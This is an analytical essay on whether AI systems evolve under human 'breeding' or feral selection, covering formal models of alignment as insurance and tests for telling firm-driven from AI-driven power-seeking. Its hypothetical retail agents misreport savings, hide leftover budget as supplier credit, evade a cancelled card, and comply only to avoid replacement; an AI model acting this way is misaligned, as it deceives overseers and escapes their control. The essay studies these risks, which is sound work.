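*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, uses the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. It makes a distinction much like the one between domesticated and feral. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens.

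Researchers have created ecosystems of this kind on a small scale. In Tierra, an experiment Boudry describes, small programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone picking the winners. The programs evolved into parasites and even parasites of parasites, though the researchers kept them confined to the experiment.

A self-copying system could do harm without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the animals it infects. The summary adds that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need.

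Boudry agrees that an AI ecosystem would be dangerous. The dispute is about how close current AI development is to becoming one.

### Many breeders with similar aims

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. Anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model with open weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all choose among the results. They say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of people, many of whom weren't thinking about breeding, produced the crops and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. Boudry adds that breeders with different tastes pull in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI will end up power-hungry.

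But the reply works only if the breeders want different things. A shepherd and a hunter could each keep the dog they liked without putting the other out of business. Retailers all want profit, and one that insists on a less profitable kind of agent may lose customers to the rest. Selection then acts on the retailers as well as their agents. Each retailer controls which agents it copies, but not which criteria for choosing agents survive. The same pressure would spread modest agents if they earned more.

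Boudry accepts that platforms could do harm by choosing models that hold users' attention, as tobacco companies did by making cigarettes addictive, but attributes the harm to human motives such as profit. That seems right about who is to blame, but the tendency to hold users' attention can still spread among models.

A trait can also spread because it impresses the people who choose between systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans control how resources are divided among them. If deceiving the human evaluators makes a system more successful than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception.

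For example, one purchasing agent saves firm A $100,000 and reports exactly that. Another saves $90,000 but writes a report that makes it look like $120,000, so the manager keeps the second agent. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgement. Judging the agents by audited savings would solve this manager's problem, but an objective measure such as revenue can still leave out the suppliers' losses.

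Boudry thinks domestication is working so far. Developers respond to bad behaviour by retraining their models, and newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better tools for aligning them. This is good evidence that developers select against bad behaviour they notice, but weaker evidence about behaviour the tests miss.

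### What breeders can observe

Müller and colleagues mainly object that farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur, milk and size, which don't affect whether humans can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might affect control. Loss of control could then be a correlated trait, as accuracy was in the arithmetic market. Boudry points to chess programs, which became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

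Neither comparison fits very well. Dog breeders selected for obedience, so breeders can select directly for controllability as long as they can observe it. A chess program gets better only at chess, but an AI purchasing agent that gets better at bargaining with suppliers might also get better at talking its manager out of a budget cut.

*Domesticated, not feral* (2026), Boudry's commentary for the journal, condenses these arguments. It accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but says Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They think a trade-off between usefulness and controllability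 makes this worse.

Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one order out of every 100,000. Firm A tests it on 1,000 practice orders and has a 1% chance of seeing the problem. It then installs the agent in 40 shops that each place 500 orders a week. That is about a million orders a year, so the firm should expect about ten disasters a year.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that people will probably see only the surface of AI systems, but replies that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genetics. Plant breeders still use radiation to create random mutations, then look for useful results. Selection isn't blind just because the person choosing can't explain how the trait works.

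Still, breeders who worked without that knowledge sometimes got results they didn't want, such as poisonous potatoes. People noticed because the potatoes made them ill, but they may get no such warning from an agent that collects access it doesn't need. AI also spreads much faster. A dog with a rare vicious streak has only a few litters, but thousands of copies of a model with a rare fault may be running before anyone first sees the fault.

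The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power led to more air pollution from fossil fuels. But Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' call to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how near the danger is.

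### What would change in a feral population

AI systems would be feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. Müller and colleagues point out that systems have already copied themselves in experiments. To evolve, feral systems would also need a source of variation, such as rewriting their own prompts or fine-tuning their own weights.

The main change would be in what makes a system spread. A purchasing agent now spreads only if a retailer thinks it is worth paying for. A feral agent would have no deployer to satisfy and would spread if it could get computing power from anywhere. A tendency to gather computing power would therefore help it much more directly than it would in a market, even if no customer gained anything.

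Boudry and Friederich add that feral AI systems, being intelligent, could plan their successors much as breeders do, and might see no reason to leave the matter to natural selection. That would weaken the evolutionary case for expecting selfish AI, but it isn't very reassuring, because the systems would breed for whatever they preferred.

A feral population might also keep some of its old traits. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems could likewise stay docile for a while, but they might go through many generations in the time dogs take for one.

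Feral AI would be hard to get rid of, because any imperfect control would favour the systems best at evading it. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Well-behaved AI could help to hunt down feral systems. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, and one that does usually dies with them. Whether AI would face a similar limit depends on how much it needs people.

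### A model of AI that depends on humans

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to find out when that would be true. The individuals in the model are AI "instances", each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. The model works in cycles of training and deployment:

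1. A self-directed instance spends all its resources on making more instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of them on a service to humans, such as public health work.
2. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c).
3. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, because its instances share weights, data and hardware.
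4. After a failure, the lineage can restore h_A successors per instance by itself. Humans add h_H for each instance that they help.
5. Humans help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The number s is their targeting accuracy, and at s = 1/2 they do no better than a coin toss.

| | After a shared failure | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Average successors of an aligned instance | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
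| Average successors of a self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

An aligned instance does worse in normal cycles but better after a failure, so alignment works like insurance. To show how many instances one fault could affect, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, when about 10,000 agents ran at once.

This insurance is valuable because growth compounds across cycles. Suppose that p = 0.02, c = 0.10, humans never make a mistake, and the lineage can't restore itself. A fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure. Over 100 cycles with two failures, a lineage that is 20% aligned ends up about 170 times as large as a fully aligned one, because the 10% growth penalty applies to every instance of the fully aligned lineage in all 98 normal cycles.

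Lo and Zhao calculate the aligned share with the fastest long-run growth:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Here r = 2s − 1, and the formula requires s to be above 1/2. A negative result means no alignment, and a result above one means full alignment. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to restore itself. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the results are:

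| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration compared with human help (h_A/h_H) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy is above this threshold:

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For a lineage that can't restore itself, this is 0.118/0.138, or about 85.5%. There is also a limit on self-restoration:

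h_max = rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

Even with perfect targeting, selection will not favour alignment once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can (a limit of about 0.20).

A lineage can cross that limit without getting better at restoring itself. If humans can restore only a fixed total number of instances, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. Suppose targeting is perfect and h_A/h_H starts at 0.03, which gives an aligned share of about 17%. If the population grows tenfold, the ratio rises to 0.3 and the share falls to zero. A lineage may also put resources into restoring itself. It will stop helping humans altogether if each unit of resources produces more restoration that way than through alignment.

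### Targeting as a public good

Someone has to spend effort finding out which AI systems have been helpful before deciding which to restore. If the resulting alignment benefits everybody, each person is better off leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people. "Targeting" humans spend effort judging AI systems, while "indiscriminate" humans help them at random. When both kinds benefit equally from aligned AI, the targeting group always grows more slowly, so targeting disappears and alignment disappears too.

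Targeting can persist if the people who do it get some extra benefit themselves, but only if enough others do it too. The minimum share of people who must target is (2 × s_min − 1)/(2 × s_T − 1), where s_T is their accuracy. If they are 95% accurate and the other numbers are as before, that share is about 79%. Below it, average accuracy is too low for any lineage to gain from alignment, so targeting brings no benefit to offset its burden.

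Retailers could have the same problem. A proper check of how an agent treats suppliers might cost firm A $20,000, and if the check pushes developers to make better agents, firm B benefits without paying. The firms could share the cost of a testing body, or a government could require the checks. The humans in Lo and Zhao's paper inherit their habits over generations, but firms can copy each other's habits much sooner, so free riding could spread faster among firms.

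### How far the model applies

Selection may favour some alignment, but too little for AI to benefit people overall. Suppose one self-directed instance harms people as much as one aligned instance helps them, and there is no limit to how strongly AI can affect human growth. More than half of the instances must then be aligned for AI to benefit people overall. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, selection favours aligning at most 20% of them, even with perfect targeting. If AI can also outgrow humans without their help, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero. AI that relies on people to restore it cannot have this effect, because it shrinks as they decline.

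These results leave out most market activity, since people pay for useful AI in normal times as well as after failures. Lo and Zhao's general model includes such rewards as B, a fraction of normal output. Selection favours full alignment if targeting is better than chance and r × B is at least c. With 95% accuracy and c = 0.10, a reward of about 11% is enough. Paying customers can therefore do far more for alignment than emergency repairs.

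The model also has no deployers, a limitation Lo and Zhao acknowledge. Its instances spend their own resources on copying themselves, whereas a purchasing agent's earnings go to the retailer, which decides whether to buy more agents. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about a world where AI systems already control their own resources than for predicting what firms will do now.

In that world, alignment that people had once enforced could fade. Suppose alignment reduces copying by 5% per cycle, humans help at random, and there are 50 AI cycles in a human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances then falls to about 8% of its starting value within one generation (0.95^50). But when human help still favours some alignment, selection can take much longer. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the population took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to its long-run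 mix. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, long enough for people or AI systems to change the rules. Nobody has good estimates of p, c or s, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### A checklist of who can stop or continue copying

The first step in checking whether humans still control an AI system's copying is to list who can keep the copying going, who can stop it, and what each of them can't do.

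| Who | How they can continue copying | How they can stop it | Limits on their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Run a model, sell it, or train a successor | Retire the model or refuse a customer | They can't recall weights that others have downloaded |
| Deployers | Renew a licence or install more agents | Cancel the licence or switch off their own agents | They can't stop other firms' copies, and may depend on their own |
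| Users | Keep paying, or campaign to keep a model | Leave for another model | The developer makes the final decision if it keeps the weights private |
| Governments | Buy AI or permit its sale | Order a company to withdraw a model | They have little reach over copies abroad or on private machines |
| Holders of open weights | Run, modify and share the model | Delete their own copies | They can't delete anyone else's |
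| AI systems that design or choose AI | Write new versions or recommend renewals | Reject versions or recommend cancellation | People can overrule them, if anyone checks |

Users can have more influence than their formal position suggests. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Boudry argues that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives people. The GPT-4o case shows that how a deployed model treats people can affect how long it stays in use, although the case did not involve deception. OpenAI still had the final say, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

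Governments can act quickly against a company within their reach. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The models were available again on July 1. A government can therefore stop the use of a model without destroying it, and the model can return once the order ends.

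That kind of order would be much less effective against open-weight models, because thousands of people may already have the files. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Such control is no longer possible for models that people have already downloaded, though a government could still apply the rule to future releases. It could also pressure companies that rent out computing power, since running many copies of a large model takes a lot of hardware.

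AI systems that design other AI, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, remain domesticated as long as humans set the tests. Humans have less control if an AI system also does the judging. Suppose firm A lets one agent read the sales reports and decide which purchasing agents to renew. The manager can overrule it, but may have stopped reading the reports. The firm could test whether it still has control by having someone make the next renewal decision without the agent's help.

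Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself. They list five properties to check:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or tools carry over to later versions
- whether something changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- whether some versions do better than others, for example in sales
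- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing or a firm's internal systems

Firm A's purchasing agents could easily have four of these. They might share a file of buying tips, edit it, earn different amounts and log in to suppliers' websites. They would lack only the ability to start new copies, which firm A could withhold by not letting them rent computing power or install software. Rana and Singh also recommend recording each version's ancestry and making every version revocable, so that a firm that finds a fault in one agent can trace and switch off all the others that inherited it.

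## Deciding whether "AI power-seeking" is the right description

Suppose firm A can trace and switch off every one of its purchasing agents. The money they manage has still grown from $2 million to $20 million in a year, and people may disagree about what to call that. At least four descriptions fit the figures:

- A firm seeks power by means of AI. Firm A's managers want to dominate the local market, and the agents are their tool.
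- An AI acquires for its principal. The managers asked only for full shelves, and the agents found that controlling more money and warehouse space helped to keep them full.
- An AI acquires for ends of its own. The agents gather money and access whether or not this helps firm A.
- An economy-wide process concentrates resources though nobody seeks that. Every retailer hands its buying to AI to keep up with the others, and nobody is aiming at anything beyond next season's sales.

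The growth figures can't tell these apart, but the descriptions predict different things when the principal, here firm A, intervenes.

| Description | Firm A changes the instruction | Firm A stops benefiting | Firm A withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm seeks power by means of AI | The agents comply, and the managers look for another way to dominate | The managers change or drop the agents | The agents hand back the money, and the managers use staff or other software |
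| An AI acquires for its principal | The agents stop acquiring | The agents stop once they learn of it | The agents hand back the money, and the acquiring ends |
| An AI acquires for ends of its own | The agents carry on where they can | The agents carry on | The agents resist, find another route, or comply and wait for a better chance |
| A process that nobody seeks | The agents comply, and rivals' agents take over the business | Firm A carries on if stopping alone would cost it more | The agents comply, and rivals' agents take over the business |

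"AI power-seeking" normally suggests that an AI seeks resources for its own ends. An agent that seeks resources for its principal does so only as a means, and it stops when the principal tells it to. If people use the phrase for all four, they will expect resistance from agents that would have obeyed, and they may try to fix the model when the problem is the firm or the market.

The tests can give false alarms. Suppose a manager tells an agent to stop buying heaters, and 500 more arrive the next week. The agent may have left a standing order running. If the manager cancels that order and the heaters stop coming, the agent probably just overlooked it. If the agent then opens an account with another supplier, it is still pursuing heaters. Obedience is weaker evidence about an agent's ends, because an agent with ends of its own may comply to avoid being replaced. It may also earn the same revenue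 as a loyal agent.

More than one description can be true, and the right one can change over time. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, expects AI companies to be the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI. But in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, it writes that if the race to build more capable AI continues, their profits will probably fall to zero because everyone will be dead. On that forecast, firms would at first seem to be gaining power through AI, and AI would seem to be gaining power for itself only later.

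### Sober's sieve

Even if the tests show that firm A's agents acquire resources for ends of their own, we would not know whether that tendency helped them spread or whether they spread for another reason. Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, discussed earlier in the cheap loan example, separates these possibilities.

Sober illustrated the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having four platforms, with holes that get smaller from the top platform to the bottom one. Balls of several sizes and colours start on the top platform. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There has been selection of green balls, but only selection for smallness, because a large green ball would have stuck and a small ball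 of another colour would have fallen through.

If acquisitiveness contributes nothing to revenue, the retailers' case is like that of the balls, with revenue as the size and acquisitiveness as the colour. Retailers select for revenue, and the agents that get through happen to be acquisitive. If acquisitiveness does contribute to revenue, the comparison is misleading, for a reason that the philosophers Goode and Griffiths gave in a debate about animal minds.

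Artiga discusses their example, the polar bear's coat, in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (2011). The coat is warm and heavy. A warm, light coat would still have spread, but a cold, heavy one would not have, so there was selection for warmth and only selection of heaviness. But suppose someone compares warmth with "improving the bear's fitness". A warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not have spread, so the same reasoning seems to show that there was no selection for warmth. This is absurd, because warmth is how the coat improves fitness.

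Artiga rejects Goode and Griffiths's diagnosis that warmth and fitness are properties at different levels, like being red and being coloured. Nothing can be red without being coloured, but a coat can be warm without helping its owner. The example still offers a lesson for the retail case. An agent that earned nothing would lose its place whether it was grasping or brilliant at bargaining, so comparing a trait with revenue can't show whether the trait matters. The useful comparison is between grasping and another trait that might have produced the revenue, such as persistence in haggling.

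That comparison is difficult if the two traits always occur together. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot favour one such trait over the other, because the two spread together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that hearts always make a thumping noise as they pump blood, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. An experimenter could check this by muffling the sound while letting the blood flow, then stopping the flow while keeping the sound. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together.

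A developer could do the same with purchasing agents. Suppose every model on sale either haggles persistently and grasps for budget, or does neither. The developer trains the two missing combinations, and firm A tries all four:

| | Grasps for budget | Does not grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Haggles persistently | $2.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Does not haggle | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |

Haggling adds $1.1 million to revenue in either column, and grasping reduces it by $100,000 in either row. But when only the original two kinds were on sale, retailers would have chosen the grasping one, because it brought in $2.0 million and the other brought in $1.0 million. Grasping would therefore have spread even though it lowered revenue. That problem would be easy to fix, since retailers would switch to the persistent, modest model as soon as someone sold it.

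If grasping had added $100,000 instead, competition would select for it, and retailers would have a reason to reject the modest model. A developer that wanted to spread modest agents would then need help from a law or better accounting of the harm.

Selection can happen without holding anything back, which the sieve doesn't show. Luque proposes a computer game in which no ball ever disappears. Each round, every blue ball makes two copies and every red ball makes one. Starting with one of each, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones after five rounds. Similarly, if retailers kept choosing grasping agents for their new shops, they could end up with mostly grasping agents without ever dismissing a modest one. An investigator would then find no decision against modest agents in the records.

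Sober's *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), an earlier reply to Fodor, also helps with the general claim that competition favours power-seeking AI. Fodor complained that there are no laws about which traits selection favours, since small animals do well in some places and large ones in others. He compared this to getting rich, which people do in too many ways for a single theory to cover. Sober agrees that the cases have little in common, but says a theory can still list several sets of conditions, each sufficient for selection to favour some trait. Likewise, "competition favours acquisitive AI" is too general to be true or false until someone says how the firms compete and what they can observe.

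### The dispute over whether AI has goals

The balls in the toy don't try to reach the bottom. So even clear evidence of selection for acquisitive behaviour wouldn't settle whether the agents have acquisitive goals. Writers on AI disagree about whether current systems have goals of the relevant kind.

Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals are drives that it has in every setting and can't give up, and they are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it. An AI system has no such self, its goals are narrow targets that depend on the context, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

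Drexler's essay in AI Prospects suggests why a model might look driven even if it isn't. Language models learn from text by people who want to survive and get ahead, and they can reproduce that behaviour when the context calls for it. Drexler regards this as a real source of trouble but thinks it is easier to correct than a drive, because a learned pattern depends on context and further training can change it. The usual argument for expecting AI to gather resources is that they help with almost any final goal. Drexler notes that this applies only to systems that act on final goals, and a system can reason about goals without having any.

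Boudry adds a test from biology. A moth whose wing markings mislead predators doesn't intend to deceive them, but the deception helps its genes spread. Boudry says that a deployed language model lacks even this kind of stake in deceiving anyone, so it only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel it.

The AI Futures Project takes the other side in its reply to Séb Krier of Google. Krier had criticised Plan A, the group's proposal for slowing AI development, for assuming that advanced AI must come as a "unitary entity with drives of its own". The group answers that people inside the leading AI companies routinely talk about models' motivations because it is "useful and predictive". Philosophers call this the intentional stance: predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The group adds that its scenario contains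 many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, since "unitary" was about whether each system has a coherent set of drives, not how many systems there are.

Both standards seem wrong for judging whether an AI seeks power. Requiring only that the description help predict behavior is too lenient. "It wants to win" predicts a chess program's moves rather well, but that is no reason to think the program will resist deletion. A stake in one's own replication is too strict a requirement, since people pursue many goals that do nothing for their genes, and some choose celibacy. If an agent gathered money in every job it had and kept doing so when told to stop, firm A would have a problem whether or not this led to more copies of the model's weights.

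The disagreement that matters in practice is about how far a behaviour extends beyond the setting where the model learned it. Several kinds of evidence would bear on that:

- Other jobs. If a model that hoards money as a buyer also hoards computing time as a scheduler and access as a bookkeeper, a general motive becomes more likely. If it hoards only as a buyer, Boudry and Drexler's account fits better.
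- Blocked routes. A learned habit should mostly fail when its usual method stops working. A motive should lead to new methods, including ones that were rare in training.
- Retraining. If a developer trains the hoarding away in purchasing and it disappears for good, the pattern was easy to modify, as Drexler expects. If it comes back in a form that the training didn't cover, it was more than a local habit.
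- Forecasts. One group of forecasters gets a one-line account of a model's motive, and another gets a record of what the model did in each kind of setting. Both predict its behaviour in 200 new situations. The AI Futures Project's claim implies that the account of the motive should add something the record lacks.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is close to the last of these and partly supports each side. Without referring to the model's motive, it would be hard to predict that the model would break its promise more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion. But reward-seeking rose unevenly across the sets of tasks, which suggests that the motive varied widely between them.

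Boudry's remark about unprompted models is becoming less persuasive. An AI purchasing agent with a standing instruction to keep the shelves full runs in a loop without waiting for a prompt. A reader of Boudry's essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals, and for increasingly long periods. Long tasks require a system to keep pursuing an aim through many obstacles, but this doesn't show that it will still pursue the aim after the task ends. That would distinguish an AI with goals of its own from one that diligently carries out its task.

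The AI Futures Project makes the better case for talking about AI systems' motivations, though Boudry and Drexler argue more convincingly that we shouldn't assume those motivations resemble an animal's. The word "drive" should be used only once there is evidence from several settings.

### Drexler's exception for firms

In a footnote, Drexler lists the exceptions to the rule that AI has no survival drive by default. The last, introduced with "or worse", is "profit maximization by AI/corporate entities". Drexler calls them all "contingent agency" and says training, design limits and governance can deal with them.

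This exception is important, though it appears only in a footnote. Training may not select models for their own survival, but a firm that loses money for long enough closes, whatever else it was good at, so its position is much closer to an animal's. He also says that many AI systems are temporary assemblies of models, brought together for a task, with no lasting entity behind them. A firm can be that lasting entity, because its bank account, contracts and records remain when it replaces the models. A firm run mostly by AI could therefore pursue resources for years even if every model inside it only answered requests.

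Drexler's claim about models can still be true, but it no longer follows that an economy full of such models will be free of agents that seek resources. Calling the risk contingent is also less reassuring. Firm A can retrain its models, but it can't stop needing a profit while its competitors carry on, so it doesn't control the condition that produces the behaviour. Governance would have to change that condition for all the retailers together.

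Drexler also argues that pessimists have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one workable design that stays under control. In the design he recommends, AI systems draw up plans, people choose among them, other AI systems carry them out with limited authority and money, and still others monitor the results. This is a good answer to anyone who says that capable AI must seek power, but it doesn't show that the design would become common under competition. If waiting for a person to choose adds two days to each of a retailer's orders, its competitors may drop that step. To become common, the design would need to be about as profitable as the alternatives, or the law would need to require it.

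### An agent that bids aggressively on orders

Local suppliers have 10,000 heaters for the winter. Firm A usually sells 4,000, but its AI agent bids for 8,000 and gets them, leaving firm B with 2,000. Reporters call the agent a power-hungry AI.

The managers then run the tests and find that the agent was not acquiring goods for its own ends. When they tell it to buy only what the shops will sell, it cuts its next order the same afternoon. When a mild December makes the spare heaters a burden, it proposes selling them. When they lower its spending limit, it stays within the new limit.

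Whether the firm was seeking power depends on what the managers wanted. If they told the agent to leave firm B short of stock, the firm was seeking power through AI. If they asked for full shelves and knew nothing about the 8,000 heaters, the agent was acquiring for its principal, and a clearer instruction would have prevented the purchase. Their ignorance excuses them only the first time. If they see what happened, like the results and leave the instruction unchanged for the next winter, they have adopted the aim of leaving firm B short.

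The remedy is corporate and competition law. Courts could hold firm A responsible for the agent's bids as they would for a human buyer's, and regulators could forbid firms from buying up supplies to keep them from a competitor. Liability would give managers a reason to find out what their agents are doing. Training the model to bid less aggressively would achieve little, because a firm that wanted aggressive bids could rewrite the prompt or license a different model.

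### An agent that hoards budget after its task ends

Firm A gives another agent $2 million to buy stock for the spring. By April the shelves are full, $300,000 is left, and the manager asks for it back. The agent reports that it has spent everything. An accountant finds that it put the $300,000 into prepaid credit with three suppliers, which it can use without approval. After the manager cancels the agent's payment card, the agent uses some of the credit to buy access to a sales database that it doesn't need for its work.

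This agent has failed all three tests. It ignored a changed instruction, kept money that was no longer doing firm A any good, and found another route when it lost permission. The last failure makes an oversight an unlikely explanation. The manager should still check whether the agent's revenue figures improve when it holds credit, since it might be holding credit to raise those figures. If they don't improve, the best description is that an AI is acquiring resources for its own ends, and "AI power-seeking" is a fair name for that.

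The main remedy is model training, and the dispute about goals bears on whether it will work. Office workers often spend the rest of a budget to avoid losing it, and a model could have picked up the habit from their emails. If Boudry and Drexler are right about this agent, the developer can add practice tasks in which the buying is finished and reward the model for returning the leftover money. If the agent has a broader motive, that training may only teach it to return money after buying stock. The developer should therefore test the retrained model in jobs that the new training left out, such as scheduling and bookkeeping, before selling it again.

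Firm A can meanwhile limit the damage by letting budgets expire and requiring a second signature for prepaid credit. It should also examine why it kept this agent. If managers renewed it for its high revenue, and the hoarding only accompanied good bargaining, there was selection of hoarding without selection for it. The developer may then be able to remove the hoarding without losing the sale. Corporate law would be less useful here, since the firm is the victim and already wants the behaviour to stop.

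### A market of obedient agents that squeezes people out

In a third case, 100 retailers of equal size each replace 12 human buyers with AI agents. All the agents follow instructions, return unused money and stop when asked. Prices fall a little, 1,200 people lose their jobs, and over the following years the retailers automate their warehouses, accounts and management in the same way. People have less and less influence over what the firms do, as in gradual disempowerment.

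Every agent passes every test, and the firms more or less pass too, since none of them set out to reduce anyone's influence. Firm A's owner dislikes the result and rehires the 12 buyers. Its costs rise, and half its customers leave for cheaper shops. Agents now buy 99.5% of the region's stock instead of 100%. This is best described as a process that concentrates resources though nobody seeks that, because one principal's change of mind barely affects the agents' share of purchases.

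Drexler gives social media recommendation algorithms as an existing example of harm without hostile goals. Companies optimised them for engagement, and the algorithms produced addiction and polarisation while doing what the companies had selected them to do. He worries more about this sort of failure than about AI systems fighting for survival.

The remedy in the retailers' case is economic policy that applies to all of them, such as the taxes and required human decisions discussed earlier, or a scheme that gives people shares in the firms. If all 100 retailers had to employ some human buyers, firm A would no longer lose customers to the others for doing so, though shops in other countries might still undercut them. Suing firm A would accomplish little, because it has broken no rule and its competitors would take its customers. Training the agents to seek less wouldn't help either, since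 they already buy only what their firms ask for.
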